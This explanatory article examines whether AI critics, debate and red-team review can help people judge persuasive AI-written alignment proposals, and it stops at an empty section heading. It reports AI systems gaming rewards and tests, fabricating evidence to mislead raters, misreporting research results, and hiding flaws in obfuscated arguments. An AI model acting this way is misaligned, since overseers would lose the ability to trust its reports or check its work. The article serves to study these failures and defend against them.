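# AI critics and adversarial review as checks on persuasive alignment proposals

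## Why might people need help judging an alignment proposal written by an AI?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. An alignment proposal is a written plan, method or argument for doing this. It might describe a way to train a model to report its own mistakes, give results from a small test, and argue that the method will still work on a much more capable model. A reader can rerun the test, but the argument is harder to check because the more capable model may not exist yet.

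Many researchers would like AI systems to do a large part of alignment research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the usual reason, which is that making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult research in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. He also explains that this approach depends heavily on evaluation, because people who can tell good alignment research from bad can train an AI on their judgments, or at least keep adjusting the system until its work improves. Without that ability, they may get work that only looks good.

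### How approval becomes a training signal

The standard way to train a model using human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have a model, the generator, produce many outputs, and human raters score them or say which of two they prefer. Ratings cost too much to collect at every step of training, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a rater would give. They then adjust the generator over many rounds so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores.

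Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The oracle reward measures what the developers want, such as a correct answer, as careful experts with no time limit would judge it. The human reward is an ordinary rater's judgment under time pressure. The training reward is an automated substitute for that judgment. Training directly optimizes only this substitute, which has picked up the raters' blind spots as well as their good sense.

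A little arithmetic shows where this can go wrong. The share of work that raters approve has two parts:

approval rate = (share of work that is sound × chance that raters approve sound work) + (share that is flawed × chance that raters approve flawed work)

The last factor is the rate of false acceptance, or how often raters approve flawed work. Training can raise approval either by reducing flaws or by getting more flawed work past the raters, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. If raters catch nearly every flaw, only better work raises the reward, but if they cannot check the work, a convincing wrong answer is rewarded as much as a right one and may be much easier to find.

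*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a definition of reward hacking from earlier work, which covers any system that scores well on a substitute measure while its performance on the real goal gets worse. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Developers have not trained the problem away. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) notes that state-of-the-art models still flatter users, pad their answers and use formatting tricks.

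### Raters under time pressure

In 2024 it was still unclear whether ordinary RLHF, with no deliberately broken reward, would teach a model to mislead real people. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a long passage, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed the benchmark's full set of tests, 34 on average.

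For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so they watched how people checked it. People wrote two or three simple tests and looked at the result, so the training reward went to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

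People then spent about 150 hours evaluating the outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

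| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | False acceptance, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

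Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The false acceptance figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase means that the errors had become more convincing. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The raters' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its argument could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version stayed consistent and made up plausible statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the code passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

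The raters kept trying on programs from the trained model, spending slightly more time (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The reward itself seems to have led the model to mislead them. When the team trained on the oracle reward instead, correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

The programming result should be discounted somewhat, because rewarding a model for passing two easy tests is likely to produce programs that pass easy tests. Still, the raters used their own tests, which played no part in training. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and are now old. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) later found a similar tendency with a more direct reward. It rewarded a model for how far it shifted a receiver's belief about historical court cases, and the model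 found shortcuts that persuaded by illegitimate means. Instructions on honest persuasion, or a first round of training on clean examples, helped for a while, but the model returned to the shortcuts because the reward had not changed.

The 2024 study doesn't show how much its results depend on the three-minute time limit. Three minutes is very little time to check an argument about a long passage, and people deciding whether to adopt an alignment proposal would take longer.

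### Would a longer look be enough?

People were already arguing about this two years before that experiment, in the comments on Jan Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed that it would suffice to build an AI that is safe enough, and good enough at alignment research, to help find better techniques, rather than solve alignment once and for all.

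One commenter objected that the plan skipped the main problem, which is that selecting for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less accurate once people optimise for it. The commenter concluded that judging a proposal under this pressure is no easier than producing one.

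A second commenter, who defended evaluation, thought its difficulty depended on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good result is far easier than finding one, but this advantage mostly disappears in subjects that rest on complicated judgements. Alignment seemed to fall somewhere in between, with some parts much easier to judge than others. The objector answered that the easy fields have precise formulations of their basic concepts and alignment does not. The defender replied that recognising a precise formulation is also easier than inventing one.

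The defender said that in a short evaluation, fooling the reader is obviously easier than doing good work. In a long one, with equally well-informed critics pointing out flaws, the defender expected good work to become easier quite quickly, though how quickly would depend on the kind of work.

The objector responded with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look to a human evaluator like good alignment proposals, and fewer would also be good. The space of documents has so many dimensions that each further demanding condition cuts the number that qualify exponentially, so nearly all the documents that look good are bad. Giving the evaluator some help makes little difference to the argument.

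Another comment illustrated this with invented numbers. It supposed that, of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, 2²⁰⁰ are proposals that look promising to a human reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A promising proposal picked at random then has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. Finding a correct one takes 100 more bits of selection for correctness, each of which halves the number of candidates, and selecting further for appearance can't provide them. Someone asked whether all those promising proposals would survive a week of study by a top researcher. The reply assumed that fewer proposals stay persuasive under more scrutiny, with 2³⁰⁰ persuasive in a training loop, 2²⁵⁰ after an expert thinks for a day, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. On those figures, a proposal that is still persuasive after five years has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being correct.

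The argument's weak point is its assumption that documents are picked at random. No writer, human or machine, chooses what to write that way. The defender made this objection, arguing that the same count would show that almost everything a human writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive and bad, which is at best half true. The objector replied that a person writing a proposal can see some of the thinking that produced it and show it to others, and that a whole train of thought is harder to fake than a finished document. But an AI's real reasoning might be so unlike ours that it would find faking a readable train of thought easier than following one.

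The count alone settles little, but it shows how much we must rely on the writing process to produce sound proposals if readers can't tell which ones are sound. A researcher trying to find the truth considers only a small share of the possible persuasive documents, and those tend to be fairly honest. An AI trained on approval has no comparable reason to limit itself to them. Carlsmith makes the same point by distinguishing between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. We often have good evidence that a colleague is mostly trying to do good research, and we rely on it more than we notice when we read the colleague's paper. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so we have to rely more on our reading of the proposal itself.

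In his reply, Leike split the claim that evaluation is easier than generation into two versions. The strong version is that people can pick out the good proposals without help, or at least never accept a bad one. Never accepting a bad one matters more, because a reviewer who rejects good proposals can have the AI write more, while a single bad proposal that gets through may do the damage. If the strong version held, ordinary RLHF would in principle be enough for Leike's plan. He thought it was unlikely to hold, but didn't rule it out for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. The weaker version is only that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was fairly optimistic about this version.

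The objector and the defender agreed that they differed over how much imperfect evaluation helps. The defender thought that whether delegating alignment work to machines is easier than doing it oneself depends on how well people can evaluate arguments about alignment. On this view, a reviewing AI helps with each flaw it finds. The objector thought that improvements in evaluation change little until evaluation is close to perfect. If that is right, even a reviewer that finds most flaws helps little, because the generator will learn to produce the ones it misses.

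### Why errors in AI-written research may be harder to see

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what alignment research consists of. Bowkis and colleagues leave out deliberate sabotage, assuming that the AIs doing the research are not pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the research may still contain errors that nobody notices, and that a developer may then release a dangerous system while honestly believing it is safe.

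The central idea is the hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success, while a fuzzy task does not. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Alignment has many of these tasks because researchers cannot put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They measure something else, such as the system's honesty in a test, and then have to decide how much they can infer from the result about the case they care about.

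Human researchers get such judgements wrong too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted a light-carrying aether for which there was no supporting evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors of AI researchers may be harder to catch:

- Training on human approval weeds out the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
- AI systems may make mistakes no human would make, so reviewers do not look for them. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model it is testing.
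- Systems with shared weights, training data and training methods may make the same mistakes, so that ten papers in agreement are worth less than they seem (which matters most when someone combines them into a verdict on safety).
- AI systems can produce far more research than people can. The connections between results become harder to trace, and reviewers have to hurry.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

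These reasons are not equally well supported. Wen and colleagues measured the approval mechanism, though on reading questions and short programs. The worry about arguments beyond human understanding concerns systems that may come later. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors are easy to catch for now. They also cite developers' own figures from 2026 for how often models misbehave on hard tasks: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples.

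In most sciences, a mistake that reviewers miss comes out later, when somebody builds on it and the result fails. In alignment, the failure that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system, and there may be no chance to correct it afterward. But Carlsmith thinks much of the field is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging, and expects the worst trouble in conceptual work, which people test mainly by thinking hard about it.

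### What AI researchers write about their own results

Even experimental work needs an honest write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to devise the method, run the experiments and write up the results.

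Neither came close to the human method's gain. Sol reached 35% of it on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for slower training and left out improvements that did not count. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both write-ups made the results look better than this. When progress stalled, the agents reran almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Both recognised in their working records that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the reruns there as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described in detail methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn on.

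Owen and Bye do not claim to know whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Their test, which covers one research problem and two main agents, does not show that training on approval caused the behaviour. Still, a reviewer of alignment proposals would face a similar problem, because the write-ups misled by leaving things out rather than by saying anything directly untrue, and omissions are hard to see on the page. The evaluators could find them because they had the working records, a numerical score and a human result to compare with, but a reader of a proposal about a future model has no such result.

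Telling an AI about a problem in its work may not be enough to get it fixed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that agents given negative feedback added caveats to their existing findings and continued in unpromising directions. Those caveats may well make a paper look more careful to its next reader.

Leike's remedy, which others in the 2022 thread also raised, is to give the reader an AI of their own. This AI, called a critic, looks for flaws in the generator's work and reports them to whoever has to judge it. A useful critic makes people reject flawed proposals more often without also making them reject sound ones. But a critic also produces persuasive text, and one commenter wondered how soon Goodhart's law would undermine that kind of help. Can a critic make people's approval depend on whether a proposal is sound, when the generator has learned to win approval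 either way?

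## How is a critic supposed to expose a flaw that a rater would miss?

A critic can point to one claim that the rest of the proposal depends on and that the rater is able to check, rather than trying to convince the rater that the whole proposal is bad. Checking that claim is a much smaller task than judging the whole proposal, and the result may be enough to decide whether the proposal is sound.

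In a hypothetical one-page proposal, an AI recommends that a developer certify a new model as honest, based on results from a lie detector. The developer built the detector to read a model's internal activity and raise an alarm when the model lies. In tests, it caught 98% of lies. The developer then asked the new model 10,000 questions, and the detector raised no alarms.

A rater might well agree. Then a critic points out that, according to the second paragraph, researchers had told the model to lie in every test case, and that the page gives no results for lies a model tells unprompted. The rater can confirm this in a minute by rereading the paragraph, and it changes what can be concluded from the detector flagging nothing. Suppose the new model lied in 50 of its 10,000 answers. A detector that catches 98% of lies would almost certainly have caught at least one. If it catches only 1% of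 unprompted lies, it would miss all 50 about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The critic has shown that the test can't support the certificate, though not that the model is dishonest.

A different critic might report that detectors of this kind have well-known reliability problems and that 10,000 questions can't represent everything such a capable model might do. This sounds at least as damaging, and a cautious rater may reject the proposal over it. But the same criticism would fit almost any proposal that uses a detector, and the rater can't check it against anything on the page. It would also mislead the generator, which would probably just increase the number of questions to 100,000, and the rater would then approve a certificate with the same flaw.

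### Critiques, debates and attacks

Researchers try to get useful criticism in several ways, which differ in what the critic is given, what it is rewarded for, and what the judge reads.

| Form | What the critic sees | What earns a reward | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single critique | The proposal, and sometimes the data or working records behind it | A good rating for the critique, a confirmed flaw, or a better revised version | The proposal and the critique |
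| Debate | The proposal and everything the other side has said | Winning the judge's verdict | The exchange of arguments |
| Red-team review | The plan, and ideally the means to try it out | A case in which the plan fails | The attack and its result |

The simplest method is a single critique. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced a paper of the same title, describes this as asking the AI, or a separate AI, to point out flaws in any proposed action. Choosing the critic's reward is harder, because a critic rewarded when a rater likes its critique has the same incentive as the generator to write things that merely sound right.

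One way around this is to judge a critique by the revision that follows it. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a method for training critics, one model answers a question, the critic comments, and the first model revises its answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a similar loop that keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct. A second check tests whether the critique was relevant and useful, because a strong model may correct itself after reading a vague remark unrelated to the mistake. This works for questions with known answers, but nobody has a list of correct revisions for the detector proposal.

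In a debate, the generator can answer back. It might reply that an appendix covers 40 unprompted lies, and the critic might respond that all 40 came from a much smaller model. Each reply gives the judge something narrower to check. A sound proposal also gets some protection from the empty sort of critique, since the generator can ask which sentence the critic objects to. (How much rebuttals help in practice is a separate matter, which later experiments measured.)

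A red-team reviewer assumes the plan will fail and tries to make it fail. To test the detector, it might train a small model to lie without setting it off, then give the judge the results. The judge can check a working attack without following any argument. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may not have tried hard or skilfully enough. A reviewer rewarded for finding any failure also has a reason to look for far-fetched ones.

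### Advice, gate or reward

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) separates methods that make honesty a model's best strategy during training from methods that detect false statements once the model is in use. For critics, it helps to divide the second group by whether a person still sees everything.

When the critique is advice, the rater reads it alongside the proposal and decides. A bad critique wastes some of the rater's time and may lead the rater to reject a sound proposal, but the rater can overrule it.

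Developers can also use the critic as a gate, so that raters see only the proposals in which it found no serious flaw. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposals are flawed, and the critic stops 90% of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones. The raters then see 100 sound proposals and 90 flawed ones. The flawed share falls from 90% to about 47%, but the flaws that remain are the ones the critic missed. If the raters rely on the same signs as the critic, they may do little better than chance on these proposals. A gate that wrongly stops sound proposals is also hard to correct, because nobody reads the ones it stopped.

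Finally, the critic's findings can go into the generator's training reward. A flaw the critic finds then lowers the generator's score, so over many thousands of rounds the generator can learn to get past the critic, just as it can learn to get past raters. This use puts by far the most pressure on the critic, and it is the one the original theory of debate was mainly about.

### Why debate might reward honesty

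That theory comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer, and both may give the same one. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which agent said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. After training, the developers can use an agent's opening answer and skip the debate.

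The approach depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an agent that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that points out the lie, and training will favour honest agents. They present this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges and not for others.

The first example in "AI safety via debate" is about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. After Bob's first statement, the judge may already have felt sure about Bali without having thought of the passport. So the debate has to go on until one of the agents doesn't expect to change the judge's mind any further, even if the judge already feels certain.

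Debates like this can be short because they follow only one line of argument. Counting prime numbers shows how much work this saves the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 50,847,535 primes below a billion, which is one too many. The judge can't count them. But Alice also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range, and that fixes the number for the upper half. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are disagreeing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. But Bob has to know at every step which half contains the mistake, so he must be able to count primes himself.

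Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem by treating the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a judge can solve only the problems in the class P. If one AI gives it a solution, it can handle any problem whose solutions are quick to check (NP). If two AIs debate in front of it for a polynomial number of turns, it can handle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof is short because problems in PSPACE already have the form of a debate. The answer is yes if the first debater can make a statement such that, whatever the second replies, the first can make another, and so on until the judge agrees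 with the first.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about the last small claim. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that, in principle, a weak judge needn't limit what debaters can prove.

People would also have to judge in an unfamiliar way. A speaker with three good points and one bad one does well in an ordinary debate, but here refuting the bad point should be enough to win, because otherwise the debate can't follow a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may keep believing a convincing point after an opponent has refuted another. The rule is also awkward for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, as many alignment proposals do. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters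 state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack it only for overconfidence.

The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its answer during the game and win with any wrong digit. This supports making a generator commit to its claims in writing before a critic replies. However, unlike these debaters, who could not lie about a pixel, a generator can lie about almost anything in a proposal that the judge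 doesn't look up.

Irving and colleagues list several ways the scheme could fail with people. One is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. Another is that two agents that have both become honest in training no longer practice exposing lies, so they may lose the skill, and then an agent that goes back to lying would win for a while.

### Who checks the critic?

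A rater who can't assess the proposal may not be able to assess the critique either. Debate deals with this by letting the generator check the critic. Another approach is to add more critics. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea that evaluation is easier than generation to critiques. It suggests that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and that the same holds at each further level. For instance, the first critique of a long proof has already picked out the steps that matter.

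They tested this with 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, using 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five kinds of exam. Some people answered a question directly. Others read two of these answers and then gave their own, which counted as a critique. At the next level, people read two answers and two critiques.

In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. A further level, tested in only two subjects, reached 93.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because each level draws on the work of more people. A majority vote among five direct answers takes about as much effort as one critique of critiques, and it scored 81.8% in mathematics. Critiques of critiques beat such votes by about nine points in mathematics and five in English and Chinese reading. In the two sets of civil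 service questions, they gained about two points, or one or two questions out of 64.

The researchers then had people judge AI models' work on harder questions, where the models did better than the people. With the larger model, people's accuracy in mathematics rose from 43.8% when they worked alone to 68.8% when they compared two of the model's answers, which was above the model's own 63.3%. Reading the model's critiques as well raised accuracy only to 70.3%, so most of the benefit came from having two answers to compare. One more level of AI criticism lowered accuracy to 65.6%, and this last level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

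When models did every level of critique, the extra levels mostly didn't improve on the first answer. On hard questions, a model that saw one right and one wrong answer gave the right one 55.5% of the time, and a model that saw two wrong answers gave a right one only 1.1% of the time. These models were small by today's standards, and current ones should do much better. A bigger limitation is that nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead anyone. A chain of critics may well correct honest mistakes but still do little about a generator that training has made good at hiding its flaws.

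### Errors that nobody can find

Even an honest critic can struggle if it knows that a proposal is wrong but doesn't know where. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found this problem while testing debate with human debaters and human judges, mostly on physics problems that were too hard for the judges. They stopped several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. One such tactic was to use vague terms and later pick whichever meaning suited the debater. With AI debaters, the solution would be to save a copy of the debater at each statement. The opponent could question that copy later, and it wouldn't know how the debate had gone since.

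They found no such rule for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it. Dishonest debaters could build one for every physics question in the study.

Formal logic gives a recipe for hiding a flaw. Suppose Alice defends a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She then splits each of them in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds her argument has 1,024 steps and one error. Bob knows that F is false, but all he can honestly say is that each step has about one chance in a thousand of being wrong.

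The judge has to compare this with the opposite case, in which Alice has an honest argument with 1,024 correct steps and a dishonest Bob insists that it contains an error. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and a critic who can't point to an error, and nearly any step the judge checks will be correct.

A well-known example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that such a number has factors without finding them. Alice claims that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without making progress on factoring, a problem so hard that people base encryption on it. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since Bob can explain that factors are hard to find. Their physics arguments were more troubling because they looked like the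 long arguments an honest debater would give.

A commenter suggested that Bob should debate whether the argument is suspicious. The reply was that Bob's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend to a layperson. Someone who has solved many physics problems may correctly sense that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, without having an argument for it. Much of an alignment researcher's judgement of a proposal is probably like this.

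Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a debate about an argument if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either sort of argument.

### Rewarding the critic for honest doubt

The simplest answer is to make the generator write out its whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates in which the honest side can always win with a realistic amount of computation, but the debaters have to write the full argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when an argument that another AI could check is quite short.

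*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes what the critic has to do. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues inside that subclaim. She earns points when Bob's later estimates turn out to be inconsistent with his earlier ones in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice also gets a reward at the start if her answer to the original question agrees with Bob's estimate of it.

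Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about one point. Because Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, hiding the flaw earns her almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer often can't find the bug but knows where bugs tend to be, and can ask for more tests until the code is likely to work, even if any single test proves little.

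This puts some sound arguments at a disadvantage. If a conclusion depends on a thousand steps that must all be right, Bob can give each step a small chance of being wrong, and Alice can't show a large error in any of his estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to have a property they call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of differing from the truth, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. For a chain of q steps that all have to hold, ρ is q.

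Evidence that accumulates does better. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to change the majority, however many studies there are. This gives a ρ of 4.

If a sound argument is stable and Alice can answer all its subclaims, she can earn a positive average reward whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, a suitable Bob can keep her average reward low with not much more computing power than she has, whether or not her argument is stable. So the protocol rejects some sound proposals to keep out unsound ones, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. It would reject an alignment proposal that rests on a long chain of necessary inferences, even if each is correct, unless Alice can find a more stable argument for it.

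In the proof, Bob's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. The main factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the splits have to be small. The guarantee is also about average rewards, so any single verdict can still be wrong. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by its definition of stability. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It builds him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so in practice ordinary training would have to find him.

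Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to do this with Llama models of one to eight billion parameters on questions about long reading passages. Neither side learned its role. Bob's probabilities stayed unreliable, and in the printed example they were all close to 50%. Alice's reward hovered around zero or below, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou argue, correctly, that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee that training will find the intended strategy. But models can't really play the game if they can't split a claim sensibly, and much larger models might be able to. Guan and Hou acknowledge that the result doesn't refute the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

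In the 2025 theory, Alice also settles on a strategy first and Bob adapts to it, so training has to follow that order. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which being honest and correct is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. That should give training a simpler target, though again only experiments can show whether training reaches it.

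### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

All these results assume that the debaters know how the judge will rule. In training, they have to learn this from verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies that process. In each round of its model, a new question arrives, a proposer answers it, a responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer, and they know only a range of ways the judge might decide.

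Rewarding debaters for winning can leave them stuck on a wrong answer. If the proposer happens to start with a wrong answer and the responder objects weakly, the wrong answer wins, and the proposer has no reason to give a different one. This happens a quarter of the time in one example that Lechner and colleagues constructed. Scoring the responder only on the rounds it could have won fixes that example. In another example, debaters scored this way can still get half the questions wrong, while two debaters that cooperate to find the right answer make at most one mistake.

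They suggest that cooperation deserves more attention, but it's hard to see how to reward it. A developer who can't tell whether an answer is correct can't reward the debaters for being correct, and Irving and colleagues insisted on a zero-sum game because debaters that share a reward might agree on a lie.

Lechner and colleagues' results about wrong verdicts matter more for alignment proposals. When a learner sees the right answers and k of them are corrupted, a good method makes few extra mistakes beyond those k. In debate, if the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d in the worst case. They chose difficult examples, and wrong verdicts may do less damage in real training. The theory also ignores limits on computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments.

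A judge's systematic bias is probably a worse problem than random mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists good human input among the assumptions a developer must make to rely on debate. Irving has warned that systematic bias in human judges can break such a scheme regardless of how the debaters are trained. He gives automated safety research as an example, because people "love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes. In the detector example, the critic can reduce the dispute to one sentence about prompted lies, but a rater who badly wants to certify the model may still decide that it doesn't matter.

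## Do people judge better when an AI critic helps them?

A full test of a critic would measure how often people approve flawed work and how often they reject sound work, with and without the critic. Few experiments have measured both error rates. Early ones counted the flaws people found, which is easier to measure. Many later ones gave people questions with two possible answers and counted how often they chose correctly.

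### Planted flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) reports an early test at OpenAI, in which paid labelers were asked to list every flaw they could find in short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. In half the cases, the labelers also saw up to eight criticisms from a model and could add any of them to their list with a click. A third of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had noted the hard-to-detect flaw they put in each one.

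Labelers listed about 50% more flaws with the model's help. That could simply mean that people click on criticisms that sound right, so the flaws planted in the misleading summaries make a better test. Labelers found those 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of the misleading summaries also checked whether the listed flaws were real, and accepted 71% of those listed with help and 73% of those listed without. Because the lists were longer with help, the number of real flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the number of mistaken ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

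Labelers also became harsher. They found some flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries without help and in 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody could tell whether the lower ratings were more accurate, because the study had no independent measure of a summary's quality. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading criticism of a good summary may look just like a good criticism of a poor one. The task was also fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, so help had little room to make a difference.

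### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain

A critic can help with a flaw only if it can put the flaw into words. To see how often critics fail to do this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In one, they kept the answer that the model scored as less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a criticism of each answer, a person judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If choosing by score gives better answers, the scores must reflect something that the criticisms leave out.

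With summaries, choosing by score gave better answers than choosing by criticisms, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Scores also did better in logic puzzles, but criticisms did better in addition problems and a multiple-choice reading test. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with flaws in the answers. For instance, a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and give the answer a lower score because that labeler's work is often weak.

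Still, the result resembles the trouble Barnes and Christiano had with physics questions, where an expert could sense that an argument was wrong without being able to show where. It also means that a critic's failure to point out a flaw is weak evidence that a proposal is sound. The models were from 2022, and current ones write much better criticism, but they also write answers that are harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues already saw both trends as their models grew.

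### Real bugs and invented ones

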